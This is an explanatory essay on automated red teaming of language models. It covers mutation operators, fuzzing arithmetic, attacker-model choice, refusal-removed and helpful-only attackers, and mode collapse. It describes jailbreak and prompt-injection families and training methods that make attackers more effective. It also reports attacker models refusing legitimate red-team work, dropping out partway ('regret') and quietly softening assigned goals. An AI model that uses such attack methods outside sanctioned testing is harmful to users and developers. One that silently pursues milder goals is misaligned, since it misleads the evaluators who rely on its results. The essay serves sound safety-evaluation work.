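# How the design of the mutation operator limits what automated attackers can discover

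## The search loop and what its mutation step can reach

Automated red teaming uses software to find inputs that make an AI system fail, on behalf of the system's maker and ideally before anyone hostile finds them. Most of it works by trial and error. A program changes an existing input, runs the system on the result, and uses the outcome to decide what to change next. The step that changes the input is called the mutation operator. It can be a random edit, a fixed rule, or a language model instructed to rewrite the input. Every attack the search finds was either produced by the operator or present at the start, so the operator's design limits what the search can discover, however good the rest of the search is.

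The method is older than language models. Around 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues built a tool that fed random input to UNIX programs to see which ones broke. Testing software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs has been called fuzzing ever since. Much of what fuzzing researchers learned about the limits of random search also applies to language-model attackers. Some of it doesn't, mostly because testers can observe far more of a running program than of a chatbot.

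### Two loops side by side

The fuzzer AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) popularised the modern version of the loop. GPTFuzzer is an early language-model attacker modelled on AFL, which makes the two easy to compare. The table draws on *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) for AFL and *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) for GPTFuzzer.

| Step | AFL | GPTFuzzer |
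|---|---|---|
| Start | Sample files from the user, or an empty file | 77 attack templates that people had written and shared online |
| Choose | The next file in a queue, with a preference for small, fast ones | A template from the pool, by a tree search that weighs past success against neglect |
| Mutate | Flip bits, do small arithmetic, insert or delete blocks | ChatGPT rewrites the template under one of five instructions |
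| Run | Execute the program on the new file | Put a harmful question into the template and send it to the model |
| Judge | Did the program crash? Did it take a new path through its code? | Did a classifier label the reply as harmful? |
| Keep or discard | Set crashes aside, add new-path files to the queue, discard the rest | Add successful templates to the pool, discard the rest |

A seed is an input from which the search makes new candidates. Scheduling means choosing which seed to change next and how many candidates to make from it, and selection means choosing which candidates to keep or discard at the end. The target is the program or model under attack, the attacker model is the language model that writes the attacks, and the judge is whatever decides whether an attack succeeded. *SLOPT* (Koike, Katsura and colleagues, 2022) divides a fuzzer's loop in much the same way, into seed scheduling,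 mutation, and execution with an update.

To detect a "new path", AFL adds a few instructions to the program that count each jump from one block of code to another in a small table. AFL adds an input to its queue if the input causes a jump that no earlier input caused, or causes a known jump a markedly different number of times (twice instead of once, say, but not 102 times instead of 101). According to *Technical Details*, from the documentation of AFL's successor AFL++, these inputs supplement earlier finds and do not automatically replace them, so the search can explore several incompatible features of a file format at once.

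Later attackers mostly keep the loop and change part of it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reduces the loop to four steps (propose, score, select, update) and uses them to describe gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and even human testers.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and attack families

Chatbot makers use safety training to teach models to refuse or avoid harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. The attacker is the user, working against the intent of the model's designer. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Somebody else plants text in material that the system will read, such as a calendar entry or a web page, to divert the system from what its user wanted. Nasr and colleagues make this distinction and add that injections usually target specific people, for instance by leaking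 private data or sending unauthorised emails.

An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same idea, whatever their wording. Families include fictional framing, writing the request in a code or a rare language, and disguising an instruction as an official system message. The boundaries between families are vague, and how finely someone divides them affects every number that follows. For example, fictional framing may be common in a search's output while one particular kind of it never appears.

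Counting families takes judgement, so researchers usually measure variety with two automatic methods. The first, Self-BLEU, measures word overlap within a set of outputs. It scores each output against the others using BLEU, a machine translation score based on how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a reference text. A high value means repetition. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, compared each generated question with 1,000 others and took the highest overlap. The second method, embedding distance, uses a language encoder to turn each text into a vector of numbers. The distance between two vectors stands in for the difference in meaning.

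Neither measure counts families. Two fictional framings, one set on a submarine and one in a monastery, share few words and may sit far apart in the encoder's space, yet they are the same attack. A search can therefore score well on both measures while repeating a single idea. Two different families aimed at the same harmful topic, meanwhile, may sit close together.

### How long a search has to wait

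Suppose each run of the mutation operator proposes an attack from a given family with probability *p*, and such an attack succeeds against the target with probability *s*. Each run then produces a working attack from that family with probability *ps*, so the first one takes 1/(*ps*) runs on average.

Böhme and colleagues derive the fuzzing version of this (with *s* = 1) in two lines. Call the expected wait *E*. With probability *p* the first try is enough. Otherwise one try is gone and the wait begins afresh, which gives

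*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(*E* + 1),

and solving for *E* gives 1/*p*. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries follows just as directly. The search comes up empty only if all *n* tries fail, so the chance is

1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the shape of this curve on records of repeated jailbreak attempts against four AI systems, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The results for each individual request followed the formula.

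If *s* = 1, so that every attack in the family works, and *p* is 0.0001, the chance of finding one is about 9.5% in 1,000 tries and 63% in 10,000. If *p* is 0.000001 instead, the chance in 10,000 tries is only 1%.

A builder could respond by running the search for longer. But suppose a second operator exists that proposes the family with probability 0.01, and the builder hands it 5% of the proposals. The overall probability becomes 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.000001, or about 0.0005, roughly 500 times what it was. The expected wait falls from a million tries to about 2,000, and 10,000 tries now find the family more than 99% of the time. The original operator would need about five million tries to match that. The price is that the original operator gets 5% fewer tries for everything it does well, which seems cheap. (The catch is that someone has to have thought of the second operator, and that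 is hardest for families nobody has imagined.)

The model treats *p* as a constant, but *p* depends on the seed as well as the operator. A rewrite of a template that already uses fictional framing will very probably use it too. Once a family has appeared and survived selection, it becomes a seed, and its share of later proposals rises sharply. Before a family appears, selection can help only indirectly, by favouring seeds from which the family is easier to reach, and the operator has to produce those seeds too unless the builder supplied them.

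Böhme and colleagues built AFLFast, a version of the fuzzer AFL with new scheduling and the same mutation operators. In 24-hour runs, it exposed six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL did not find. They still describe the gain as one of speed. They argue that the probability of getting from one path to another stays the same because the operators do, and they expect AFL to find the remaining three if it runs for longer.

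### Three ways to miss a family

#### The operator cannot produce it

An operator's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. For a family outside the support, *p* is zero, so the search cannot find it with any budget.

In principle a language model gives every string some tiny probability, but in practice builders introduce gaps in what it can reach. GPTFuzzer works with single messages, and Yu and colleagues converted multi-turn templates to that form before they started, so it can't find attacks that depend on a gradual conversation. Its operators also rewrite the template but leave the harmful question alone, which rules out every family of attacks that works by disguising the question. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation because a defender could simply match keywords. Sampling settings can also put strings out of reach. Perez and colleagues drew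 each next token (a word or a piece of one) only from the most likely candidates that together made up 95% of the probability, so every other token had a probability of exactly zero at that step.

Some recent systems widen the range of attacks they can reach by changing what they mutate. *RedDarwin* (2026) evolves executable attack procedures instead of prompts, so a mutation can alter how the attack interacts with the target or what it does with intermediate results. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent edits the code of an attack strategy, runs a fixed-budget experiment, and keeps or reverts the change. Such systems can at least represent multi-step attacks, but that does not guarantee that the editing step will often propose unfamiliar ones.

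#### The budget is too small

A family inside the support can still be too rare to turn up in the tries available, and fuzzers get far more tries than language-model attackers. AFL often generates 80,000 inputs from one seed in about a minute. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, was producing about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects when *STADS* (2018) described it. GPTFuzzer had 500 queries per question in one experiment and 50,000 for a set of 100 questions in another. The evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues had 800 queries per scenario. *AdversaBench* (2026) stops after at most five iterations per seed.

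With *s* = 1 and *p* = 0.001, a search finds the family 0.5% of the time in five tries, 39% in 500 and 55% in 800. At *p* = 0.000001, a fuzzer running at AFL's pace would take about twelve minutes on average, while a search with 800 queries would succeed in fewer than one run in a thousand. An operator that is merely capable of producing an attack is therefore good enough for AFL but nearly useless for a language-model attacker.

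An attack's success rate on single tries is a poor guide to how it does over a long run. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini by the share of harmful requests on which at least one try succeeded. The attacks were ADV-LLM and a method from Hughes and colleagues that only makes random surface changes to the prompt. The random changes did worse than ADV-LLM on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

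The explanation lies in how the per-try success probability varies across requests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that although each request gives way exponentially fast, the average over requests usually improves much more slowly, as a power law, because a few requests with minute probabilities hold out. Feng and colleagues describe the spread with a Beta distribution (a flexible curve over the values between 0 and 1) and obtain, for large *N*,

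success after *N* tries ≈ 1 − *C* · *N*^(−α),

where *C* is a constant and a small α means that many requests have probabilities close to zero. From 100 tries per request they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) cites later work in which the power law gives way to exponential growth at large enough *N*.

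These forecasts are useful for planning a budget, but the formula climbs towards 100% for every attacker because a Beta distribution puts no weight on exactly zero. It therefore assumes that nothing lies outside the support. It also tracks requests rather than families, so an attacker that breaks every request with the same trick looks perfect.

#### The search throws away the steps that lead there

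Some attacks are several changes away from any seed, and the versions in between don't work. Böhme and colleagues illustrate this with a toy program that crashes only on the four-character input "bad!". Their operator picks one of the four characters at random and replaces it with one of 256 values, so the probability of any particular correct change is 1/4 × 1/256, or about one in a thousand. The program checks the characters one at a time, and each correct one opens a new path. AFL keeps inputs that open new paths, so the search can find the crash in four stages of about 2^10 tries each, or about 4,000 in all. With AFL's original scheduling it would take about 256,000, because AFL spends too long on each seed. Generating random four-character strings would take about 2^32 tries, or four billion.

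A search that used the same one-character operator but kept only crashing inputs would do even worse. The starting input, "bill", differs from the crashing input in three letters, and each mutation can fix only one. The result doesn't crash, so the search discards it and never reaches the crashing input. The same operator could reach it if the search kept intermediate results.

If an attack needs *k* changes and each has probability *q*, a search that keeps every partial success needs about *k*/*q* tries, while one that must make all the changes at once needs about 1/*q*^*k*. For three changes at 1% each, that is about 300 tries compared with a million.

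GPTFuzzer's basic rule is to discard any template that fails. When it tests a template on 100 questions together, however, one success is enough to keep it. Nasr and colleagues wrote that a yes-or-no score ends up "essentially turning the problem into a random search". They had a separate critic model grade every attempt from 1 to 10, and passed both the grade and written feedback to the attacker model. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) goes further by returning even attempts that score zero to the seed pool, and its later mutation prompts include past attempts with their scores and the judge's reasons.

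The three limits are hard to tell apart from a search's results. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of 29 prompt-injection scenarios within 800 queries, while human competitors, counted as one group, succeeded in all of them. Working attacks therefore existed in every scenario where the search failed. The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, as one would expect if *ps* was zero or nearly zero in the remaining scenarios, or if the search had settled on seeds that led nowhere. At a glance, Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks. They also point out that the comparison somewhat favours the humans, because hundreds of people took part and the search had a single run per scenario. The best individual who attempted all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

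### Where the comparison with fuzzing breaks down

The waiting-time arithmetic and the three limits apply to any search that proposes candidates at random, but software fuzzing and attacks on language models differ in the feedback they receive. After each run, AFL has a record of which code ran, even if nothing crashed. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a language model: full access to its internals, access to its output probabilities, and access to the final text alone. Attackers of commercial models often have only the final text. Their position is similar to that of older black-box fuzzers, which observe only crashes and therefore, as *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) notes, cannot detect other changes in a program's behaviour. GPTFuzzer uses AFL's loop without the record of executed code that made AFL effective, and Yu and colleagues class it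 as black-box.

Full access would not fix this by itself. A language model runs much the same code on every input while the numbers passing through it change, so there is no obvious equivalent of a new path. The usual substitute is a critic's grade, which is weaker because it is another model's opinion of how close an attack came, whereas AFL's table records something that happened in the program. An attack graded 6 out of 10 can look close without being one change away from success.

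The judge's verdict is also less reliable than a crash, which is hard to mistake. GPTFuzzer's classifier agreed with human labels on 96% of replies and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless ones, which was better than the alternatives Yu and colleagues tried, including GPT-4. But if only one try in a thousand truly succeeds, a false positive rate of 2.7% produces about 27 false successes for every real one, and the false ones enter the pool as seeds. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

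*Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) reports that when a program expects highly structured input, as a compiler does, most random byte changes produce malformed files that fail an early check and never reach the deeper code. Yu and colleagues expected something similar for prompts, and said they used a language model as the mutation operator because random edits would produce nonsense that was unlikely to jailbreak anything. The success of random surface changes against GPT-4.1-mini suggests they ruled such edits out too quickly. A chatbot has no parser that rejects a misspelt request. Fluency still helps, because many families of attack (a plausible story, a fake company policy) can hardly exist without it. But a language model achieves that fluency by concentrating its proposals on the forms to which it assigns the highest probability, a tendency called mode collapse when severe, and this puts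 improbable forms effectively out of reach in a search of a few hundred tries.

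## Choosing the attacker model

A mutation operator that has to write persuasive text would ideally use the most capable language model available, but most capable models have been safety-trained to refuse harmful requests, and they often refuse to write jailbreaks. Software fuzzing doesn't have this problem, because a fuzzer like AFL flips bits in a file regardless of what the file is for.

In the waiting-time formula, refusal lowers *p*, the chance that a run proposes a given attack family. If an attacker model refused a share *r* of its runs at random, every family's probability would fall to *p*(1 − *r*). An attacker that refused 80% of the time would need five times as many runs, which a large enough budget could cover. In practice, refusals cluster on particular goals. Where the attacker always refuses, *p* is zero, and no number of additional runs will produce the attack.

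### What a reluctant attacker leaves in the logs

In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) considered Meta's Llama-3.3-70B as a model for attacking targets over several turns of conversation. Across 100 harmful goals, it produced a usable attack for 16%, 21% and 17% of them against the three targets. Even if every usable attack had worked, the attack success rate over all goals could not have exceeded 21%. Someone who saw only the success rate might think the targets had resisted four attacks in five, when the model had produced no usable attack for most of the goals.

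The refusals took two forms. In the first, the model declined in plain prose where the attack program required a structured reply, with the plan and the next message in named fields. The program could not parse the reply, so the run stopped, sometimes on the first turn. In a log this looks like a formatting error. If the scoring script drops such runs, the success rate covers only the goals that the attacker model did not refuse. If the script counts them as failed attacks, it treats the attacker's refusals as successful defenses by the target.

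In the second form, the model filled in every field correctly but never wrote a real attack, so the attacker and target had a long exchange with no jailbreak attempt in it. This is much harder to spot because the program runs to the end, the target replies politely and the judge finds nothing harmful. The log looks like that of a robust target until somebody reads the attacker's side of the conversation. Rahman and colleagues say that code can enforce the output format and so reduce the first problem. (It might also convert some open refusals into the second kind, which would make the results harder to interpret.) Extensive work on the prompts made the second problem rarer, but not rare enough to use the model across the full set of goals.

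They used three sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, because no other models they tried complied consistently. They call this the most significant limit on how far their findings generalise, and warn that the results may not hold for more capable or differently aligned attackers.

Compliance alone doesn't make a model a good attacker. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer) the same 70 harmful requests and the same nine targets, with ten turns per conversation. DeepSeek-R1 obtained the highest possible harm score on 90% of the requests, counted across the targets. Qwen3 235B, a larger Qwen3 model, did so on 12.86%. It often revealed its planned questions or its strategy to the target, despite instructions to keep them hidden.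 At other times it confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

Qwen3 235B's conversations also drew 2,003 refusals from the targets, against 801 to 1,236 for each of the other three attackers. On their own, those refusals would look like strong evidence of good safety training. A team that had only Qwen3 235B could have judged all nine targets safe, even though several of them complied with most of the requests when other attackers were used.

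Attackers can also stop partway through an attack. Hagendorff and colleagues saw DeepSeek-R1 stop once it recognised that a jailbreak had succeeded, sometimes citing ethical constraints. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and ask nothing more, while Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for detail. When an attacker stops early, the harm score rises and then falls, and someone looking only at the score could think the target had started to resist again.

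#### Goal softening

An attacker may also write a genuine attack on a milder goal than the one it received. For example, an attacker told to obtain working instructions for a fraud might ask how such frauds generally operate, and the target might answer in full. A judge that compares the reply with the original goal will record a failure, making the target look robust against a request it never received, while a judge that checks only whether the reply sounds harmful may record a success. If the target rarely refuses but few attacks succeed, that is a reason to suspect that the attacker is softening its goals.

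Several builders guard against it. *Auto-RT* (2025) checks whether a rephrased prompt still matches the original goal before deciding whether to evaluate the target's safety. *CHASE* (2026) trains its attacker with a score that penalises drift from the original intent by multiplication. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, do the same, and spell out the arithmetic. A judge model gives each attack prompt marks from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the goal (*f*), compliance with the assigned strategy (*c*) and coherence (*h*), and the prompt's score is

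*f* · (*c* + *h*) / 200.

A fluent prompt with *c* = 8 and *h* = 9 scores 0.85 if it is fully faithful and 0.085 if its faithfulness is 1. With a plain average of the three marks, the unfaithful prompt would still score 0.6, enough to make softening worthwhile.

It is less clear how much of this drift comes from safety training. An attacker that learns from the target's replies can also drift because targets answer milder requests more often. The same remedy applies to both causes, but a less inhibited attacker model would remove only the drift that comes from safety training.

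#### Reasoning that ends in refusal

Reasoning models can begin to refuse before they produce any visible output. Bullwinkel and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Qwen3.5-9B on one such task. The model restates its instructions, identifies them as a request to bypass another system's safety measures, concludes that its own rules forbid this, and declines. The program then sent the refusal to the target, GPT-4.1, as if it were an attack. GPT-4.1 replied with a kind offer of support, which any judge would mark as safe.

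This attacker succeeded on 0.5% of the goals in HarmBench. We can learn almost nothing about GPT-4.1 from that rate, because the same attacker model reached 71% after training. The training scored the attacker's reasoning as well as its prompts, and gave the reasoning zero if it showed no commitment to the attack. The attacker's self-censorship had mostly disappeared after about ten training steps.

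A reasoning model can also refuse because it misunderstands the task. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* that DeepSeek-R1 refused because it took the harmful request as addressed to itself, and they left it out of their attackers. The same model did best for Hagendorff and colleagues, who used a different prompt and a simpler set-up. A refusal rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, and a builder should measure it again after changing the prompt.

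### Removing refusals does not supply skill

One response is to use a version of the model whose refusals somebody has already removed. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several of these against GPT-4.1, alongside ordinary chat models and models that they had trained to attack. The table gives the share of HarmBench goals on which each attacker succeeded, according to the benchmark's own classifier. "Ordinary" means the released chat model, with its safety training and no training as an attacker. (The paper's word for this is "base", which elsewhere usually means a model with no chat training at all.)

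| Attacker | One message | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusals removed | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to attack | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to attack | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B, refusals removed | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o, refusals removed | 6.5% | 11.5% |

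The three rows for Qwen2.5-14B are the most informative because they hold the underlying model fixed. In multi-turn attacks, the trained version reached 91%, a reported gain of 31 points, which implies 60% for the ordinary model. The version without refusals reached 55%. With 200 goals, five points is about one standard error, so the gain from training is far too large to be noise, but the lower score without refusals isn't good evidence that removing them did harm. Removing them didn't help, though, and the version without refusals was also slightly behind in single messages and on both forms of a second benchmark, AdvBench.

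In an example from the paper, the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B opened its message by saying it was a prompt for the other AI, set up a thin fictional frame, and then more or less restated the harmful request. GPT-4.1 refused. The attacker had cooperated fully but seems to have lacked skill. The trained version used its fictional frame to ask for specific details, although training also narrowed its attacks to a few such framings.

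Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is "necessary but insufficient". Their results support "insufficient" better than "necessary". The ordinary Qwen2.5-14B reached 60% with its refusals in place, and the trained attackers started from ordinary chat models, so training addressed both refusal and skill. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) deliberately starts from a safety-trained model and similarly finds that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can turn it into an effective attacker, even for kinds of goals not included in the training.

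The comparison has other limits. Refusal was evidently not the main obstacle for Qwen2.5-14B, so removing it could help only a little. Removing refusals would be most likely to have a large effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which censored itself almost completely, but the comparison doesn't include a version of that model without them. (A related model, Qwen3-8B, reached 10% in single messages without its refusals.) The trained attackers had also practised against GPT-4.1 itself, unlike the others. The trained attackers did well against three models they had not practised against, with the 14B attacker succeeding on 82% to 88.5% of HarmBench goals in multi-turn attacks, but these were small open models and probably easier targets.

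The attackers' size is the biggest limit. Nearly all had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Bullwinkel and colleagues restrict their conclusion to relatively small models. A frontier model might already have the skill and fail only because it refuses to attack. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did worst of all, which seems to count against this, but its score rose from 11.5% to 35.5% when it used Crescendo, an existing method that escalates gradually over a conversation. Some of the skill can therefore come from the instructions around the model, and a low score may mean only that the instructions were poor.

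### Strong models as attackers

Kritz and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested the idea on frontier models of the time. Most of the capable models refused to help with jailbreaking by default. Even after the researchers persuaded a model to take part, it sometimes started refusing again partway through, which they call "regret". The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this so often that they could not use it. OpenAI's o3 mostly did it after the attack was over, when it no longer mattered.

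An approach developed on a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned ten of twelve other models into usable attackers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 97.5% of 200 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, about as well as experienced human red teamers. So refusal training had hidden these models' ability to attack without removing it. Against the more robust Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best attacker, o3, reached 60.5%.

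Part of that success came from strategies written by human red teamers. Each attacker first chose its own strategy and had up to ten rounds to make it work. If it failed, it received eight human strategies, one after another, with up to ten rounds for each. These helped most against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also gave the attackers more tries, but Kritz and colleagues had found diminishing returns beyond ten rounds on one strategy, so the extra tries probably don't explain all of the gain. The attackers could carry out some attacks that they had not proposed, which means a strong and willing model can still have a very low *p* for a family that it would execute well.

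In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how much the attacker's general ability matters. They note that earlier studies had mostly used lightly safety-trained attackers such as Vicuna-13b, because better-aligned models refused. The models that complied were also weak, so the effect of compliance could not be separated from the effect of ability. To separate the two, they used non-refusing versions of 22 models and ran four existing attack methods on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They measured ability by MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and counted a goal as achieved if any of up to 25 tries succeeded.

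Better models made better attackers, and success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. The size of the gap predicted the success rate well for most targets. Write logit(*x*) for ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which stretches a score between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale, and define the gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

The median trend across targets is then

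logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

When the attacker and target have equal scores, δ is zero and the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 50% on the test should break about 4% of the goals against a target that scores 80%. With the scores swapped, it should break about 83%. A builder who uses last year's attacker against this year's model should therefore expect the success rate to fall, even if the new model's safety training is no better.

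The formula has exceptions among both targets and attackers. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their test scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy or unusual safety training. They also warn that a weak model trained specifically to attack might beat the prediction. The trained Qwen2.5-14B seems to be such a case, with 91% against a target well ahead of it in general ability. The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because Panfilov and colleagues gave every target a protective system prompt, but an MMLU-Pro score clearly doesn't measure whatever the attack training added.

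They also found that an attacker's success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of the test than with the scientific and technical ones. They suggest that success depends on persuasion and psychological insight, but note that the correlation does not establish a cause and that a multiple-choice test does not measure persuasion. When they kept the same attacker but used a better judge inside the loop, the share of goals broken in 25 tries hardly changed. The better judge only improved the choice of which single attack to put forward. At least in the attack method they tested, someone with a fixed budget gains more from spending on the attacker than on the judge.

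### Helpful-only models

A laboratory can use a helpful-only model as its attacker, an option outsiders usually lack. Such a model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI does this. One experiment compared repeated independent attacks with attacks refined through feedback from the target, and its attacker was "an internal helpful-only model" that was prompted but not trained further. In another set of controlled experiments, the attacker started as a helpful-only model and then trained against a defender.

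Neither experiment shows how much the absence of refusals contributed, because the attacker was helpful-only throughout. For the final GPT-Red, an attacker that learned by playing against many defenders, Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, which was then OpenAI's best frontier model. Even before that training, GPT-5.5, with a single attempt and no access to the target, roughly matched human red teamers in a set of prompt-injection scenarios. Prompt injections against simulated data may provoke fewer refusals than requests about weapons or self-harm, so this result doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would have worked equally well for every kind of jailbreak.

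Researchers outside the laboratories have to find a model that complies, prompt one that initially refuses until it complies, train their own, or use one with its refusals removed. Rahman and colleagues did not pursue the fourth option, partly because they lacked time and resources and partly because they think safeguards should be deliberately removed only in controlled settings with restricted access. Their position is reasonable, but it means that outside tests of frontier models will often rely on whichever attacker models happen to comply.

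### A check to run before the search

All of these failures are cheap to detect before the search starts. The builder gives the attacker model a few dozen goals from each harm category, using the exact prompt and program of the planned search, and reads what comes back. Three numbers are worth recording for each category:

- the refusal rate, meaning the share of outputs in which the attacker declines, openly or in its reasoning, including those that the program could not read;
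- goal drift, meaning the share of actual attacks that pursue something milder than, or different from, the assigned goal;
- the valid-attack rate, meaning the share of all outputs that contain a real attempt at the assigned goal.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes a usable test for drift in its instructions to the attacker, which state that a reply to the attack should also answer the original request. The valid-attack rate should be measured separately because an output can avoid refusal and drift and still fail, for example by answering the harmful request itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this often enough in multi-turn training that they gave such outputs a score of zero.

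Small samples are enough to find the worst gaps. If none of 30 outputs in a category is a valid attack, the true rate is very probably below 10% (with no valid attacks in *n* outputs, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*). Running the attacker against a target known to be weak also helps. If it fails there too, its failures against a strong target are little evidence that the target is robust.

The breakdown by category matters because an average can hide a category in which the attacker fails completely. Suppose an attacker writes valid attacks for 95% of fraud goals and 5% of self-harm goals, and 40% of valid attacks succeed in both categories. The measured success rates will be 38% and 2%. The target's maker will then work on fraud and neglect self-harm, although the target is equally weak in both. Hagendorff and colleagues found that 7.89% of the targets' replies on cybercrime received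 the highest harm score, against 2.31% on drugs. The targets may guard drug questions better, or the attackers may have pushed less hard on them, and success rates alone are not enough to tell which. Where the valid-attack rate is low, the builder can give the category to a different attacker model or, failing that, report it as "not tested".

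## Testing the model for repetition before the search starts

An attacker model that passes those checks can still show mode collapse, writing much the same attack every time. It samples likely text most often, so a few forms of attack make up most of its output and rare ones seldom appear in a short search.

Some of this imbalance comes from the model's initial training text, and the further training that chat models receive often makes it worse.

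### Why chat models favour typical text

In preference training, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers like the ones that scored well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning they favour familiar text even when it is no better. To check this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher probability under a base model (one with no chat training) tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

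A short derivation turns the bias into a prediction. Fix a prompt, and let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the original model gives to an answer *y*. Suppose the raters' scores follow

reward(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α ln *p*(*y*),

where *u*(*y*) is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training looks for a new distribution *q* that earns a high average reward without moving too far from *p*, and a coefficient β sets the penalty for moving. The best *q* under those terms is a standard result:

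*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) · exp(reward(*y*)/β).

Substituting the reward turns the bias term into an extra power of *p*(*y*):

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) · exp(*u*(*y*)/β).

Among equally good answers, the last factor is constant, so the tuned distribution is the original one raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescaled to sum to 1. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1.

If three equally good answers have probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and α equals β, then γ is 2. The squared probabilities are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The average number of tries needed to find the rarest answer rises from 10 to 46. The increase is far larger for rarer answers, and a fourth answer that started at 0.001 (taken from the third) would go from 1,000 tries to about 460,000.

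The power applies to each text's probability, so an attack family's share of the output also depends on how many wordings it is spread across. Suppose two families each have a probability of 0.5, but one always uses the same stock wording while the other is equally likely to take any of 100 wordings. Squaring each text's probability gives 0.25 for the first family and 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025 for the second, so the stock wording makes up 99% of the output. On this model, preference training would most reduce the share of families that have no standard phrasing.

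γ is uncertain for any real model. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, but γ also depends on β, which varies between training runs. HelpSteer's raters judged ordinary answers, so any effect on attack writing would have to carry over from those.

Preference training is probably not the only cause either. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety at each stage of training for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released the intermediate versions. Their measure was the average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, across 15 tasks. The version trained to reason lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and another 4% in preference training. Its examples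 came from two teacher models. The version trained to answer directly, with examples from more sources, lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23% in preference training. Both finished with a little over a third of the original variety.

The lost variety was mostly in meaning. On a story-writing task, the reasoning version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the lost variety had consisted of the base model's many different wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, most of the narrowing remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. A builder should therefore compare attacker models on the variety of their valid attacks, because including invalid ones would make a model that often writes nonsense look creative.

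Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training cannot, on their own, restore the model's variety. Their main test was to suppress the model's written reasoning, which didn't work. That test provides little evidence about changes to the prompt, which matter a great deal.

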